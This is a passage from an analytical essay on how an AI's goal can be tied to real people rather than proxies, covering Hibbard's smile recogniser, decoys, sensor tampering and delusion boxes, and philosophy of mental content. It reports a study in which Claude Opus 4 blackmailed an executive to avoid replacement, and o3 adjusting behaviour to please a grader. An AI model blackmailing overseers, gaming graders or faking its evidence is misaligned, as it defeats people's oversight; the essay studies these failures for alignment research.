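Hibbard had given up on freezing the concept. Hibbard's *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) proposed two sets of learning processes. The first continually learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from "the currently recognized set of humans". The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first recognises. In 2006 Hibbard repudiated the hard-wired version and asked Yudkowsky to criticise the new one.

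The revision is circular because the recogniser determines whose agreement counts. Suppose it recognises ten nurses, and the robot shows them a talking doll. If the nurses say that the doll is not human, the recogniser learns to reject dolls, as Hibbard intended. But if the recogniser already accepts dolls, they can vote too, and the robot can bring in eleven dolls that call themselves human and outvote the nurses on every later question. The procedure can therefore entrench a bad initial concept of a human as well as protect a good one, and the 2004 paper doesn't explain how to choose the first set of recognised humans. Yudkowsky's own objection was that the AI would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

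Hibbard also set conditions for a fair test of his idea. The AI should recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how. It should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. It should average happiness to avoid favouring a larger or smaller population, give unhappiness more weight, and model both individuals and their relationships. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. That was too harsh on the rules about death and averaging, which block real failures, though they only cover how to add up people's happiness once the AI has identified the people. Only the condition on recognition bears on decoys, and it assumes the AI can recognise people accurately, which is the point in dispute.

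### When the smile is real

*Magical Categories* ends with an objection that holds even if no decoy fools the AI. Suppose the AI has a perfect concept of a human smile, one that covers exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is strong enough, it can fix their faces in a permanent smile. A better recogniser doesn't help, because the smile is only evidence of the happiness that Hibbard wanted.

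| What is in Ana's bed | A smile? | A smiling human? | Is Ana well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, recovered and smiling | yes | yes | yes |
| A smiling doll | yes | no | no |
| Ana, ill, with her face fixed in a smile | yes | yes | no |
| Ana, drugged into constant pleasure | yes | yes | people would say no |

Intelligence could even make the problem worse. An AI rewarded for smiles might sometimes promote happiness by mistake if it confuses the two, but if it can clearly tell them apart, it will pursue only smiles.

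Another SL4 subscriber, Robin Lee Powell, raised the last case in the table, in which an AI that wants people to be happy finds their pleasure centres and leaves them switched on. Hibbard answered that people don't recognise someone in that state as satisfied with life. He said they look for physical activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and that the AI would recognise satisfaction the same way. He also counted what people say they want as part of how they express their emotions.

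This is a real improvement on smiles, because the more evidence the AI requires, the harder that evidence is to fake. Fixing a face takes one intervention, while making Ana look, for years, like a woman with friends, interesting work and opinions of her own may be nearly as hard as giving her that life. But the protection lasts only while giving people such lives is easier than faking the evidence. An AI that could simulate a whole town of contented people, each with friends and a job, might find that easier than looking after a real town.

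### Networks that learned what faces look like

In 2008 it was reasonable to doubt that a machine would learn a concept as intricate as a human face. Generative networks have since learned to produce images of nonexistent people that few viewers can tell from real photographs. Katja Grace finds this hopeful in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She uses *d* for the distance between the values people try to teach an AI and the values it learns. Since people's own values differ, she argues that *d* only needs to be small enough, not zero. If an AI learns her values as well as networks have learned faces, she thinks it may well carry them out better than she does.

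Grace also answers the argument that human values are fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, would ruin the result. A face without a nose doesn't look human either, but networks don't leave noses out. Children do when they draw from memory, and people make the same kind of mistake when they try to write down human values from memory. More data should make *d* smaller. Her main exception is a system that only pretends to have the intended values, for which *d* could be anything.

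The comparison with faces is good evidence that networks can learn human categories, but a face generator produces typical examples, whereas an agent pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest. Suppose a robot can bring about a million different scenes, and its recogniser is wrong about only 100 of them, which contain decoys that it scores above any real person. A robot that picked a scene at random would choose a decoy once in 10,000 times, but one that picks the highest-scoring scene will choose a decoy every time.

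Designers can combine the two tasks by having a generator propose realistic scenes and a recogniser choose among them. This works well for images and keeps the search away from bizarre results. But like Yudkowsky's conservatism about strawberries, it also keeps the AI away from unfamiliar ways of making people better off.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disputes the assumption that the AI would search for the highest score at all. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he argues, much as Turner does, that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. What the agent comes to value depends on which rewards it received and what it was thinking before each one. If Ana's robot was thinking about Ana when it earned its rewards, it might come to care about her. Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he argues that the smiley-face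 example doesn't clearly refute it, because the example rests on beliefs about how powerful minds develop that are hard to state and harder to test.

Pope's objection is fair in that nobody has shown that a smile-trained AI would want smiles. But it also undermines Hibbard's assurance, since an agent shaped by its history of rewards may value something that neither man considered. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* replies to people who think a smarter AI would surely know what "make people happy" means. It grants that GPT-4 could already explain what is wrong with pumping isolated people full of opioids. So Hibbard was right that advanced systems would not mistake a smiley face for a person, but their goals need not be based on that knowledge.

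### A word printed across a face

A small experiment can show how two concepts that agree in training can give different answers on new data. The company Aligned AI built a benchmark called HappyFaces from photographs of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every other face has "SAD", so an algorithm can classify them all correctly using either the word or the expression. If a later image shows a smiling face with "SAD" on it, the two methods give different answers. Aligned AI expects an ordinary network to classify by the word, because it is more prominent than the expression.

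The benchmark doesn't treat either answer as correct, since the designers might have wanted a program that reads text. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression, and a person can then pick the intended one by answering a single question about a conflicting image. The algorithm also gets unlabelled images that include all four combinations of word and expression. The "mix rate" is the share of these images in which word and expression conflict, and a low mix rate makes the task harder.

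When the benchmark came out, the best method was Aligned AI's own. It reached an accuracy of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75, so these figures are less impressive than they look. An algorithm that used the word for both classifiers would also average 0.75 on the balanced test images, because it would get every word right and half the expressions.

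Aligned AI compared its method with one from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which learns a small set of different classifiers that all fit the labelled data, then uses a little extra information to choose among them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* altered several standard datasets so that a misleading cue predicted the label perfectly, for example by showing every waterbird against water. Methods designed for weaker misleading cues should fail here, since a classifier that relies on the cue makes no training errors for them to correct. The *Diversify and Disambiguate* method works best on HappyFaces at a mix rate of about 50%, where word and expression are statistically independent. If each word and each expression is equally common, their correlation is 1 − 2*m* at a mix rate of *m*, so it is still 0.8 when *m* is 10%.

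Ana's robot would do the equivalent if it noticed from unlabelled experience that smiling things and people are not always the same, and asked which of them matters. That would be valuable, and would take much less labelling than telling the robot about every kind of doll. But the robot would first have to come across some dolls, and HappyFaces has only two concepts to find. One reader of Aligned AI's post argued that the task resembles sorting images into four clusters, and that an algorithm prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. Neither of the two concepts is happiness, and even the correct "expression" classifier would accept a forced smile.

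### Detectors of people

Systems that detect people can already mistake an image for a person. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected the image of a person onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X. The car's driver-assistance system treated the projection as a pedestrian and slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour. To catch such errors, the researchers proposed a set of small networks that check an object's surroundings, surface, lighting and apparent depth. These networks reject a flat projection, but a mannequin has a solid surface and real depth, so it might pass some of these checks.

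Detectors also miss real people, some groups more than others. In 2023, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. A robot that serves whatever its detector accepts would neglect many children.

False detections and missed people matter in different ways once an agent acts on the detector's output. A driving system has no use for posters and mannequins, so it meets them only by chance and usually loses only a little time when it mistakes one for a person. An agent whose goal is to satisfy detected people has a reason to seek out or create such false detections. Failing to detect a person causes harm even if the agent never looks for errors, because the agent gives that person no weight in anything it does.

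### Simulated users

A decoy for a conversational AI only has to write what a user would write. Developers often train such systems on conversations with simulated users because real ones are slow and expensive. Williams and colleagues did this in their experiments on manipulating user feedback. The training then rewards the AI for pleasing the simulated user. The target "whoever writes the user's messages" fits every training conversation, and so does "a person who needs help", if the AI treats the simulation as practice for helping real people.

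Today's models often notice that a situation may be artificial, and this changes what they do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. It learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested.

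If the model's behaviour depended mainly on concern for real people, it should have been more careful with an executive it thought was real. It was less careful, possibly because it behaved well to satisfy an examiner when it suspected a test, though there are other possible explanations. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed, so whatever led it to suspect a test may also have made blackmail less likely. The result does show that tests with simulated people can give a misleading picture of how a model treats people it thinks are real.

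In a 2023 podcast, Yudkowsky offered a wild guess that a system trained very hard to predict humans might like tiny things that meet its definition of a human and are much easier to predict than people. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the related argument that a system trained to please its users may prefer substitutes for them that take fewer resources.

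The argument does not require the AI to regard a substitute as fully human. Suppose its goal gives weight *w*ₕ to satisfying a person, at cost *c*ₕ, and weight *w*ₛ to satisfying a substitute, at cost *c*ₛ. With a fixed budget, the AI achieves more of its goal through substitutes whenever

*w*ₛ/*c*ₛ > *w*ₕ/*c*ₕ.

A concept of a person that is almost right can still fail badly. If a substitute counts for only 1% as much as a person but takes a thousandth of the resources, the AI advances its goal ten times as much per unit of resources by spending them on substitutes instead of people.

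The calculation assumes that the AI adds up satisfaction over as many users as it can make. A goal to help the particular people who have asked for help would give it no reason to create more. In his reply to the podcast, Pope rejects the more basic assumption that a language model wants to predict text. He compares its predictions to water, which flows downhill but never digs a lakebed to get lower. When a prompt tells models that they can influence which texts they will be trained on, they don't simply choose the texts that are easiest to predict. People's brains constantly predict what they are about to see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions come true. Pope later conceded that he had somewhat overstated the human case, because some human rewards may depend on how predictable things are.

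His reply is convincing for systems trained only to predict text. It is weaker for those trained by reinforcement to please someone, since the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour to suit what it believed the grader wanted. That doesn't show that any model would replace its users with something easier to please. A dissociation test could offer a customer-service agent a choice between resolving a difficult complaint from a real customer and closing a hundred easy ones from automated accounts, when both count equally towards its score. The agent would be told that only real customers matter, and it would have to know which accounts are automated.

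### Goslings and gulls

Animals also find their own kind by features that other things can share. A newly hatched greylag gosling learns to follow the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother. Konrad Lorenz, who made this process of filial imprinting famous in the 1930s, made sure goslings saw him first, and they followed him instead. Domestic chicks also have an unlearned preference. Johnson and Horn found in the 1980s that chicks raised in the dark approach a stuffed hen more readily than a box, and that they approach a stuffed hen with jumbled parts about as readily as a whole one if its head and neck are intact.

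A decoy can even draw a stronger response than the original. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and Niko Tinbergen found that they peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus. These pointers work because decoys rarely appear in a nest and chicks can't make them.

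## What makes a representation about a distant object

A frog catches flies with the help of brain cells that become active when something small and dark moves past. This activity correlates with the fly, but equally well with the light the fly reflects and the pattern that light makes on the retina. The distality problem in philosophy of mind is to explain why the activity is about the fly rather than the light or the pattern. It is a more general form of the question about Ana's robot, and it interests philosophers because ordinary perception somehow solves it. When you see a chair across the room, you take it for a solid object at a distance, not a pattern on your retina. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out, you would not walk over to sit on it.

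A mental state can't simply be about whatever causes it, because then nobody could ever be wrong. If Joan takes a small fox for a cat, the fox has caused her "cat" state, so the state would have meant "cat or small fox" all along. The state would also be about every link in the causal chain that produced it. When someone hears a dog, the dog, the sound and the movement of a tiny bone in the ear all lead to the same thought. A better theory has to single out one cause without appealing to what the thinker or a teacher meant, because meaning is what the theory is supposed to explain.

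In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson distinguishes the problem of distality from another dispute about the frog. People who agree that the frog's state is about the thing in front of it may still disagree about whether the frog represents that thing as a fly, as food or as something small, dark and moving. He calls this the vertical problem and distality the horizontal problem. A theory can solve one without solving the other. The doll in Ana's bed is an example of the vertical problem, and the recording played into her camera is an example of the horizontal one.

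### Several routes from one object

Fred Dretske based his account of representation on information. In his terms, a state *R* indicates a condition *C* if *C* holds and, given normal background conditions, P(*C* | *R*) = 1. Indication can't be mistaken, since *R* does not indicate *C* when *C* is absent. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, just as a diseased heart can fail to pump blood properly.

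Natural selection alone doesn't settle which link in a causal chain a representation is about. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into the oxygen-free mud where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they swim up and die. Either their magnets have misrepresented where the mud is, or they have correctly represented the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured detecting both the mud and the field, because the bacteria find the mud by following the field.

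Dretske conceded in 1986, in a passage Garson quotes, that an organism with only one way of detecting something has no clear capacity to misrepresent it. But suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight (stimulus *S*₁) or by sound (*S*₂), and either is enough to produce *R*. Then *R* is not about either stimulus, since the other produces it just as well. It is about the snake, which is the common source of both.

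But every occurrence of *R* also comes from "*S*₁ or *S*₂". Dretske's answer was that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat comes to recognise the snake's smell, the list of stimuli that trigger *R* grows while the snake stays the same, so no fixed list can be what *R* is about. By this standard, a frog that had only one visual sign for flies and could not learn another would represent neither the fly nor the retinal pattern in particular. This is a serious problem, because it seems to deny definite content to any perception an animal is born with. Dretske later gave up learning as a general requirement. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that dropping function doesn't help either, because newer theories that rely on information alone still assign content to the wrong link.

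### Which connection depends on which

Jerry Fodor wanted a criterion that doesn't rely on functions. According to him, a state is about *X* if it is a law that *X*s cause it, and if every other cause depends on that law while the law doesn't depend on them. For example, foxes sometimes cause a person's "dog" state, but only because dogs cause it. If dogs lost the power to cause it, foxes would too, but dogs could keep that power if foxes lost it. The dependence must also hold at a single time. Otherwise, a dog's salivation would mean food, since a bell makes a trained dog salivate only because of food the dog received earlier.

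A pellet flicked past a frog triggers its state only because flies do, which looks promising. The retinal pattern is the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* works through the case of a dog, and the reasoning carries over to a fly whose whole influence passes through one pattern *P*:

fly → *P* → *R*.

If flies changed their appearance, they would stop triggering *R*, but the pattern *P* would still trigger it. If *P* stopped triggering *R*, flies would stop too. So the fly's connection to *R* depends on the pattern's, but not the other way around. By Fodor's own test, *R* is about the pattern. Cohen's agent exploits the same asymmetry when it holds a piece of paper between the box and the camera.

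Real flies produce many patterns, which gives the theory a different problem. The frog could lose its response to any one pattern and still respond to flies through the others, and each pattern could still trigger *R* if flies looked different. There is then no single connection that all the others depend on, so the theory gives *R* no content. Electrodes are also a problem for the theory, because they could produce *R* in the brain whether or not flies ever did.

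### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan derives a state's content from how the animal uses it. The frog's visual system produces the state, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue uses it. To find the content, we look at the occasions on which this mechanism helped ancestral frogs survive, and ask what the state had to correspond to for the mechanism to do its job in the usual way. The job is feeding the frog, which neither light nor a retinal image can do, so the state means that there is frog food at this place and time. On this account, the state can represent something beyond the retina without a second sense or any learning.

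The philosopher Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state *B* in response to red. The kimu enjoy this state and climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory *B* means "no snorf here", although a kimu might never have seen a snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red", and points out that the kimu would eagerly join the snorf if somebody planted a red flag among them.

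Millikan accepts and defends the verdict. She argues that what a state represents need not be what triggers it, since otherwise no tortoise could think of something as food, because nutritiousness is invisible. But the red flag is a dissociation test, and the kimu fail it by walking straight to the predators. Even if Millikan is right about what *B* represents, we have to know about red to predict where the kimu will go. A history of selection can determine what counts as a mistake without giving the creature any tendency to avoid that mistake.

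Karen Neander argues that a perceptual system represents what it has the function of responding to. Certain cells in a toad's midbrain respond to a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm and ignore food of the wrong shape. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition that toads never had, so on her account the toad represents a small, elongated, moving thing, and the frog represents a small, dark, moving thing.

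Neander adds a rule to explain why the content is the distant object and not the light that reaches the eye. Selection favoured responding to both, but it favoured responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. The content is therefore the object. However, this rule can also move the content past the intended object, as the strawberry farm lay beyond the strawberry. Peter Schulte imagines insects that turn red after eating potassium, and toads that need potassium and so snap at red insects. The toads' response to red was a means of responding to potassium, so by this rule the content is potassium, a hidden property of the kind Neander meant to exclude.

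### What stays fixed while the stimulation varies

Tyler Burge objects that theories based on function imply that plants and bacteria have representations, even though such representations would explain nothing. He says representation begins with perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a thing's size, shape or colour as the same while the stimulation changes. Schulte combined this idea with a functional theory in *Perceptual representations* (2015), and in 2018 he used it to address the distality problem.

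Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* quotes Schulte's example of a toad looking at an object 1 cm high. The toad's cells respond whether the object's image spans 2° of the visual field or 32°, at distances of about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. The object is present each time, but no single retinal pattern is. A long list of patterns would also cover every case, so Schulte adds that the content must be the most natural cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. If several causes are equally natural, he chooses the most immediate, so his toads represent red and not potassium.

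Garson considers the appeal to naturalness ad hoc. He also argues that constancy is just one way of mapping many stimuli onto one state, so Dretske's older argument is what actually supports the conclusion. Balthazar objects that the toad's ancestors might have been able to cope with changing light but lived where the light never changed. Each kind of object would then have produced the same stimulation every time, and the stimulation would be as good a candidate as the object for what the toad's state represents. A capacity for constancy therefore rules out the stimulation only if the stimulation actually varied during selection.

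Balthazar's main objection concerns colour. The light that reaches the eye is the product of the illumination, the share the surface reflects and the share that gets through the air. In clear air, a white sheet that reflects 80% of 100 units of light sends 80 units to the eye, and so does a grey sheet that reflects 20% of 400. The visual system has to separate these factors. Balthazar argues from the details of how it does this that some proximal stimulation is present in every normal case after all.

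The accounts differ most visibly in what they count as an error:

| Account | What the frog's state is about | Snapping at a moving pellet | Snapping when an electrode imitates the retinal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, one fixed route | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| Fodor, one retinal pattern | the pattern | correct | correct |
| Millikan | frog food | error | error |
| Neander, Schulte | something small, dark and moving | correct | error |

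### Whatever all the sensors agree on

Dretske's argument from several routes suggests a practical remedy, giving Ana's robot a camera, a thermometer and a heart monitor. Suppose each is wrong in 1% of cases, independently of the others, and the robot learns from 1,000 correct labels. "Ana is well" gets none of the labels wrong. "The camera shows her well" gets about ten wrong, and stating those exceptions takes about 81 bits by the earlier count. Goals about the thermometer or the heart monitor have the same problem, because each sensor sometimes fails when the others don't. Several sensors therefore narrow the choice of referent by eliminating goals about any single one of them.

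They do not eliminate "whatever all my sensors agree on". The three readings match in about 97% of cases, and when they match, all three are wrong only about once in a million times. Where they differ, the robot can follow the majority. The resulting rule errs only if at least two sensors fail together, which has the probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one case in 3,400. Among 1,000 labels there will most likely be no such case. With five sensors it would be about one in 100,000. So every added sensor is further evidence against a goal about a single device, and at the same time makes it rarer for the data to contradict a goal about their consensus.

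Dretske's appeal to learning works against a fixed list of stimuli, but not against the rival "whatever my sensors agree on", which contains no list and still applies unchanged if a fourth sensor is added. Garson describes the rat's mechanism as having the function of responding to whatever stimuli it happens to recruit. This shows that no finite list is the content, but the description is still about stimuli. Schulte's preference for natural causes doesn't help much either, because agreement among sensors is a single relation, and it is easy to state for a robot that already has a model of its own equipment.

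To tell the two goals apart, the robot needs cases in which all its sensors are wrong together and the label is still right. Such cases almost never happen by accident, so the designers would have to stage them, as the trusted operator of the SmartVault does. If the robot can ever observe what the operator knows, that becomes one more sensor that would also have to be wrong. Frogs don't need staged cases, because a frog still goes hungry when all its senses wrongly indicate a fly.

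Extra sensors still help because a robot that aims to make their readings agree must tamper with most or all of them, which takes more work and is easier to notice than tampering with one. The advantage disappears if all the readings pass through one program that the robot can alter.

### Words and goals in trained systems

Philosophers have begun to apply these theories to AI, mostly to the words of language models. Some hold that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things that words stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the text's history can connect the model to those things. People wrote "Ana" because of Ana, and a model that picks up the word from them may use it to refer to her, just as most people can refer to Aristotle while knowing little about him. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025)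 accepts that facts outside the mind help to fix reference, but doubts that a speaker's intentions are irrelevant.

This matters less for a value pointer than one might expect. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) treats the words in a model's output as referring to things without assuming that the model itself refers to anything. Similarly, "Ana is well" in the robot's message could be about Ana because people have used that name to refer to her, even if the robot sends the message only to get a label of 1.

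Theories of function bear more directly on goals. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training with natural selection because both are optimization processes and both provide a sense in which a state works normally or goes wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on a theory by Nicholas Shea that allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution. The comparison is reasonable, but it creates a problem for distality. Millikan could argue that a frog represents something beyond its retina because retinal images don't feed frogs. But labels do for a network what food does for a frog, since training strengthens whatever produced a good label, whether or not the patient was well. If the network's functions come from its training alone, they may concern the label rather than the patient's health. If they come from the designers' purpose instead, a robot that pursues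 labels is defective, but it could be defective in the way the kimu are and keep pursuing labels.

Some versions of teleosemantics don't make content depend on history. The usual test case is Swampman, an exact copy of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp. If content requires a past, he has no thoughts. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* defends a version on which he does have thoughts, because the best explanation of them is still that they are optimized to match the world, much as a wish to win explains a grandmaster's moves. On such a view, the content of a robot's goal would depend on how the robot works now, regardless of what its training rewarded.

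A system must also have a goal before that goal can be about anything. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces goals and that supervised learning, in which a system copies correct answers, does not. The image classifier AlexNet learned to label pandas, but its answers had no effect on which picture came next. DQN, a system that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, had to value moves that earned nothing immediately but led to points later. That is a good reason to say that DQN pursues something, but it doesn't determine whether DQN pursues success in the game or a high score, which were the same thing in its training.

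A reward's contribution to such a goal can be read in two ways, which paul_dfr calls "constitutive" and "evidential" in a forum comment. On the constitutive reading, which is the textbook one, the agent optimizes the reward signal itself. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* notes that if reward is simply an input, stimulating someone's brain could give them a highly rewarding life. On the evidential reading, the signal works more like a perception, and the agent uses it to estimate how much value there is. In a slide presentation, de Font Reaulx defends this reading, on which minds optimize a latent quantity and learn about it from reward signals.

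Unlike Cohen's reward maximizer, an agent that treats reward as evidence about a latent quantity could discount a reward it had faked. But the agent's representation of that quantity must also refer to something, and reward signals alone can't determine what.

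## Defining the goal over the AI's model of the world

To treat its data as evidence, an agent needs to represent what the data is evidence about. Its world model contains candidates, such as a latent variable for Ana's fever. One family of remedies therefore computes utility from these variables instead of from the image, the note or the reward. Hibbard, who in 2001 wanted to build a recogniser of happy faces into a machine's goal, worked out the best-known version a decade later.

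### From observations to hidden states

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. His own agents receive no reward. Such an agent predicts the history *h* of actions and observations that a plan would lead to, and applies a utility function directly to that history. If the designers don't know the right function, the agent holds a pool of candidates *U* and weights each by its probability given the history:

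*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*), summed over the candidates.

Dewey calls these agents value learners. Their designers still have to specify what counts as evidence for one candidate over another.

*Universal agents and utility functions* pictures a reward maximizer as pushing up bars on a screen without being able to connect them to any pattern in the environment. Dewey's agent has no reward. It judges predicted futures by its current utility function, so it gains nothing by changing that function to give higher numbers later. But its utility still depends on observations, so an agent that values images of a healthy Ana can gain by playing a recording into the camera.

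Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, puts a step between the history and the utility. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment. Each candidate model *q* is a program that may use random numbers, and a program of length |*q*| has prior probability 2^(−|*q*|), so shorter programs start ahead. The agent picks the *q* that maximizes

P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|),

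where P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce the observations in *h* in response to the actions in *h*. The agent then considers each sequence *z* of hidden states that the model might have passed through, assigns it a utility, and takes the average:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*), summed over the sequences *z*.

If the utility for Ana's robot is 1 when Ana is well and 0 when she is not, its average is the probability that she is well, given everything the robot has seen and done.

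The robot's estimate depends on its own actions as well as on what its camera records. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to Ana being well, then shows its camera an old recording of her smiling. Its history includes playing the recording, and its model predicts a smiling image whether she is well or ill, so the probability stays at 60%.

Looking at her honestly won't raise the probability on average either, but it helps the robot choose a treatment. Suppose a drug cures 80% of ill patients and makes 10% of healthy ones ill, and the camera is accurate. If the robot gives the drug only when the image shows Ana ill, she ends up well with probability

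0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92.

While the recording plays, the robot has to decide without knowing which case it faces. Giving the drug yields 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86, and withholding it yields 0.6. Playing the recording therefore leaves the robot at least six percentage points worse off, with no benefit.

Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, and he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He cared about the dogs themselves, not the sight of them. When he watches a film on television, he sees things that aren't real, but he knows it is a film, so it changes his beliefs about the story and not about the kitchen.

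### A variable the agent never sees

Hibbard's first example is a world small enough to analyse completely. It has three hidden variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each either true or false. At every step,

*s*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ xor *v*ₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value otherwise,

*r*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁,

*v*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁.

"Xor" gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent has sensors for *s* and *v* but not for *r*. At each step it guesses *r* and scores 1 if it is right. It can also flip a switch that replaces both sensor readings with values it chooses, which is a simple delusion box. Nothing it does affects the hidden variables.

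The designers can't name *r* in the utility function because the agent starts without a model, so there is no *r* to refer to. Instead, they write that the guess should equal "the environment variable that is not observed", and leave the agent to find out which variable that is.

So the agent spends a training period exploring. As long as no random flip occurs, its readings usually run through a cycle of seven pairs. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in a cycle of seven. If the agent overwrites its readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so something behind the sensors must have kept track of the position. Hibbard checked 1,458 simple candidate rules by computer, and only the true rule, written in either of two equivalent orders, produced the right cycle. Cohen's agent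 runs much the same experiment with its sheet of paper and learns that its reward follows the camera, whereas Hibbard's agent is trying to find out what the world is like and learns that it keeps changing behind the sensors.

After training, the agent has to decide whether to keep overwriting its readings. With its sensors intact it knows *r* exactly, because *r* is just the previous value of *s*, which it saw. If it overwrites them, it has to run its model forward from the last true reading, and it misses every random flip. A flip reverses the value of *r* at four of every seven later steps. After 70 blind steps, 40 of the 70 possible flips would each have reversed the current value. Two reversals cancel out, so the agent's prediction is right if an even number of those 40 flips occurred, which has the probability

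(1 + 0.98⁴⁰)/2 ≈ 0.72.

(The 0.98 is 1 minus twice the 1% chance of a flip.) The accuracy keeps falling towards that of a coin toss:

| Blind steps | Flips that would matter | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.51 |

Fake readings can't make up for this because the score depends on *r*, not on the readings, so the agent leaves its sensors alone. Hibbard's second example shows that the variable doesn't have to be invisible. The agent observes a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step, and has to predict it one step ahead. It can expect to be right 87.5% of the time if it keeps watching and 50% if it doesn't.

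The protection depends on the agent still having something to learn. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking. If we set the chance of a flip to zero, the agent's guess is still certain to be right after 350 blind steps or a million. Overwriting the sensors still wouldn't benefit the agent, but it would no longer have a downside either, so a trivial advantage, such as saving the camera's power, could be reason enough to do it. Patients are not deterministic, so Ana's robot would normally have good reason to keep watching her. But if it became almost certain that she would recover, it would have little reason to keep watching, and if it stopped, it wouldn't find out if it was wrong.

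Hibbard proved that such an agent would not rewrite its utility function into one that is easier to satisfy, because it judges the rewrite by its present utility function, and a future self with other aims would score no higher on that function. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement, and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program. The last assumption is false in any hospital where a technician can read or alter the program.

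Hibbard acknowledges that he gives two examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. Both are also easier than Ana's ward in an important way, because he decides in advance which variables are the agent's sensor readings and which belong to the environment.

### Finding John Smith

Hibbard suggests that a more realistic utility function might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The designers write this before the agent has learned its model, so they must specify John Smith, for example by giving his name, his address, a description and some photographs. The agent then looks for the structure in its model that fits. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can do this and leaves out the details. In the three-variable world, a single phrase is enough because exactly one variable is unobserved. If there were none, or several, the phrase would not identify a variable.

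When nothing in the agent's model fits the goal, the agent either fails or keeps exploring for a match. It may also find a match in a model that is wrong. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while drying his hair. Hibbard regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading. They are also easier to notice than a subtly wrong match.

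Even a good match may not last. The agent uses only the most probable model, so one more observation can make it switch to another, and the utility function's references to John Smith and his health must then be matched to the new model. Hibbard accepts that bindings may change in an agent that keeps learning. He thinks people work this way too, first learning a model that contains their mother and then attaching their motives to her. But the two-step definition doesn't ensure that the new match agrees with the old one. For example, an early model might describe each patient by a single level of health, and a later one by organs, infections and hormones. Several combinations of these might fit the specification of "healthy" about equally well, and some of them would leave John Smith in pain.

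The most worrying possibility is that the specification matches a record of John Smith. In Hibbard's examples, it can't match the sensor readings, because the utility function is defined in terms of an environment variable and the readings don't count as one. But in a hospital, the nurse's notes, the patient database and the picture from the wall camera are all part of the environment. A name, an address and a photograph fit John Smith's file at least as well as they fit John Smith, since the file contains all three and his address is not a physical feature of him.

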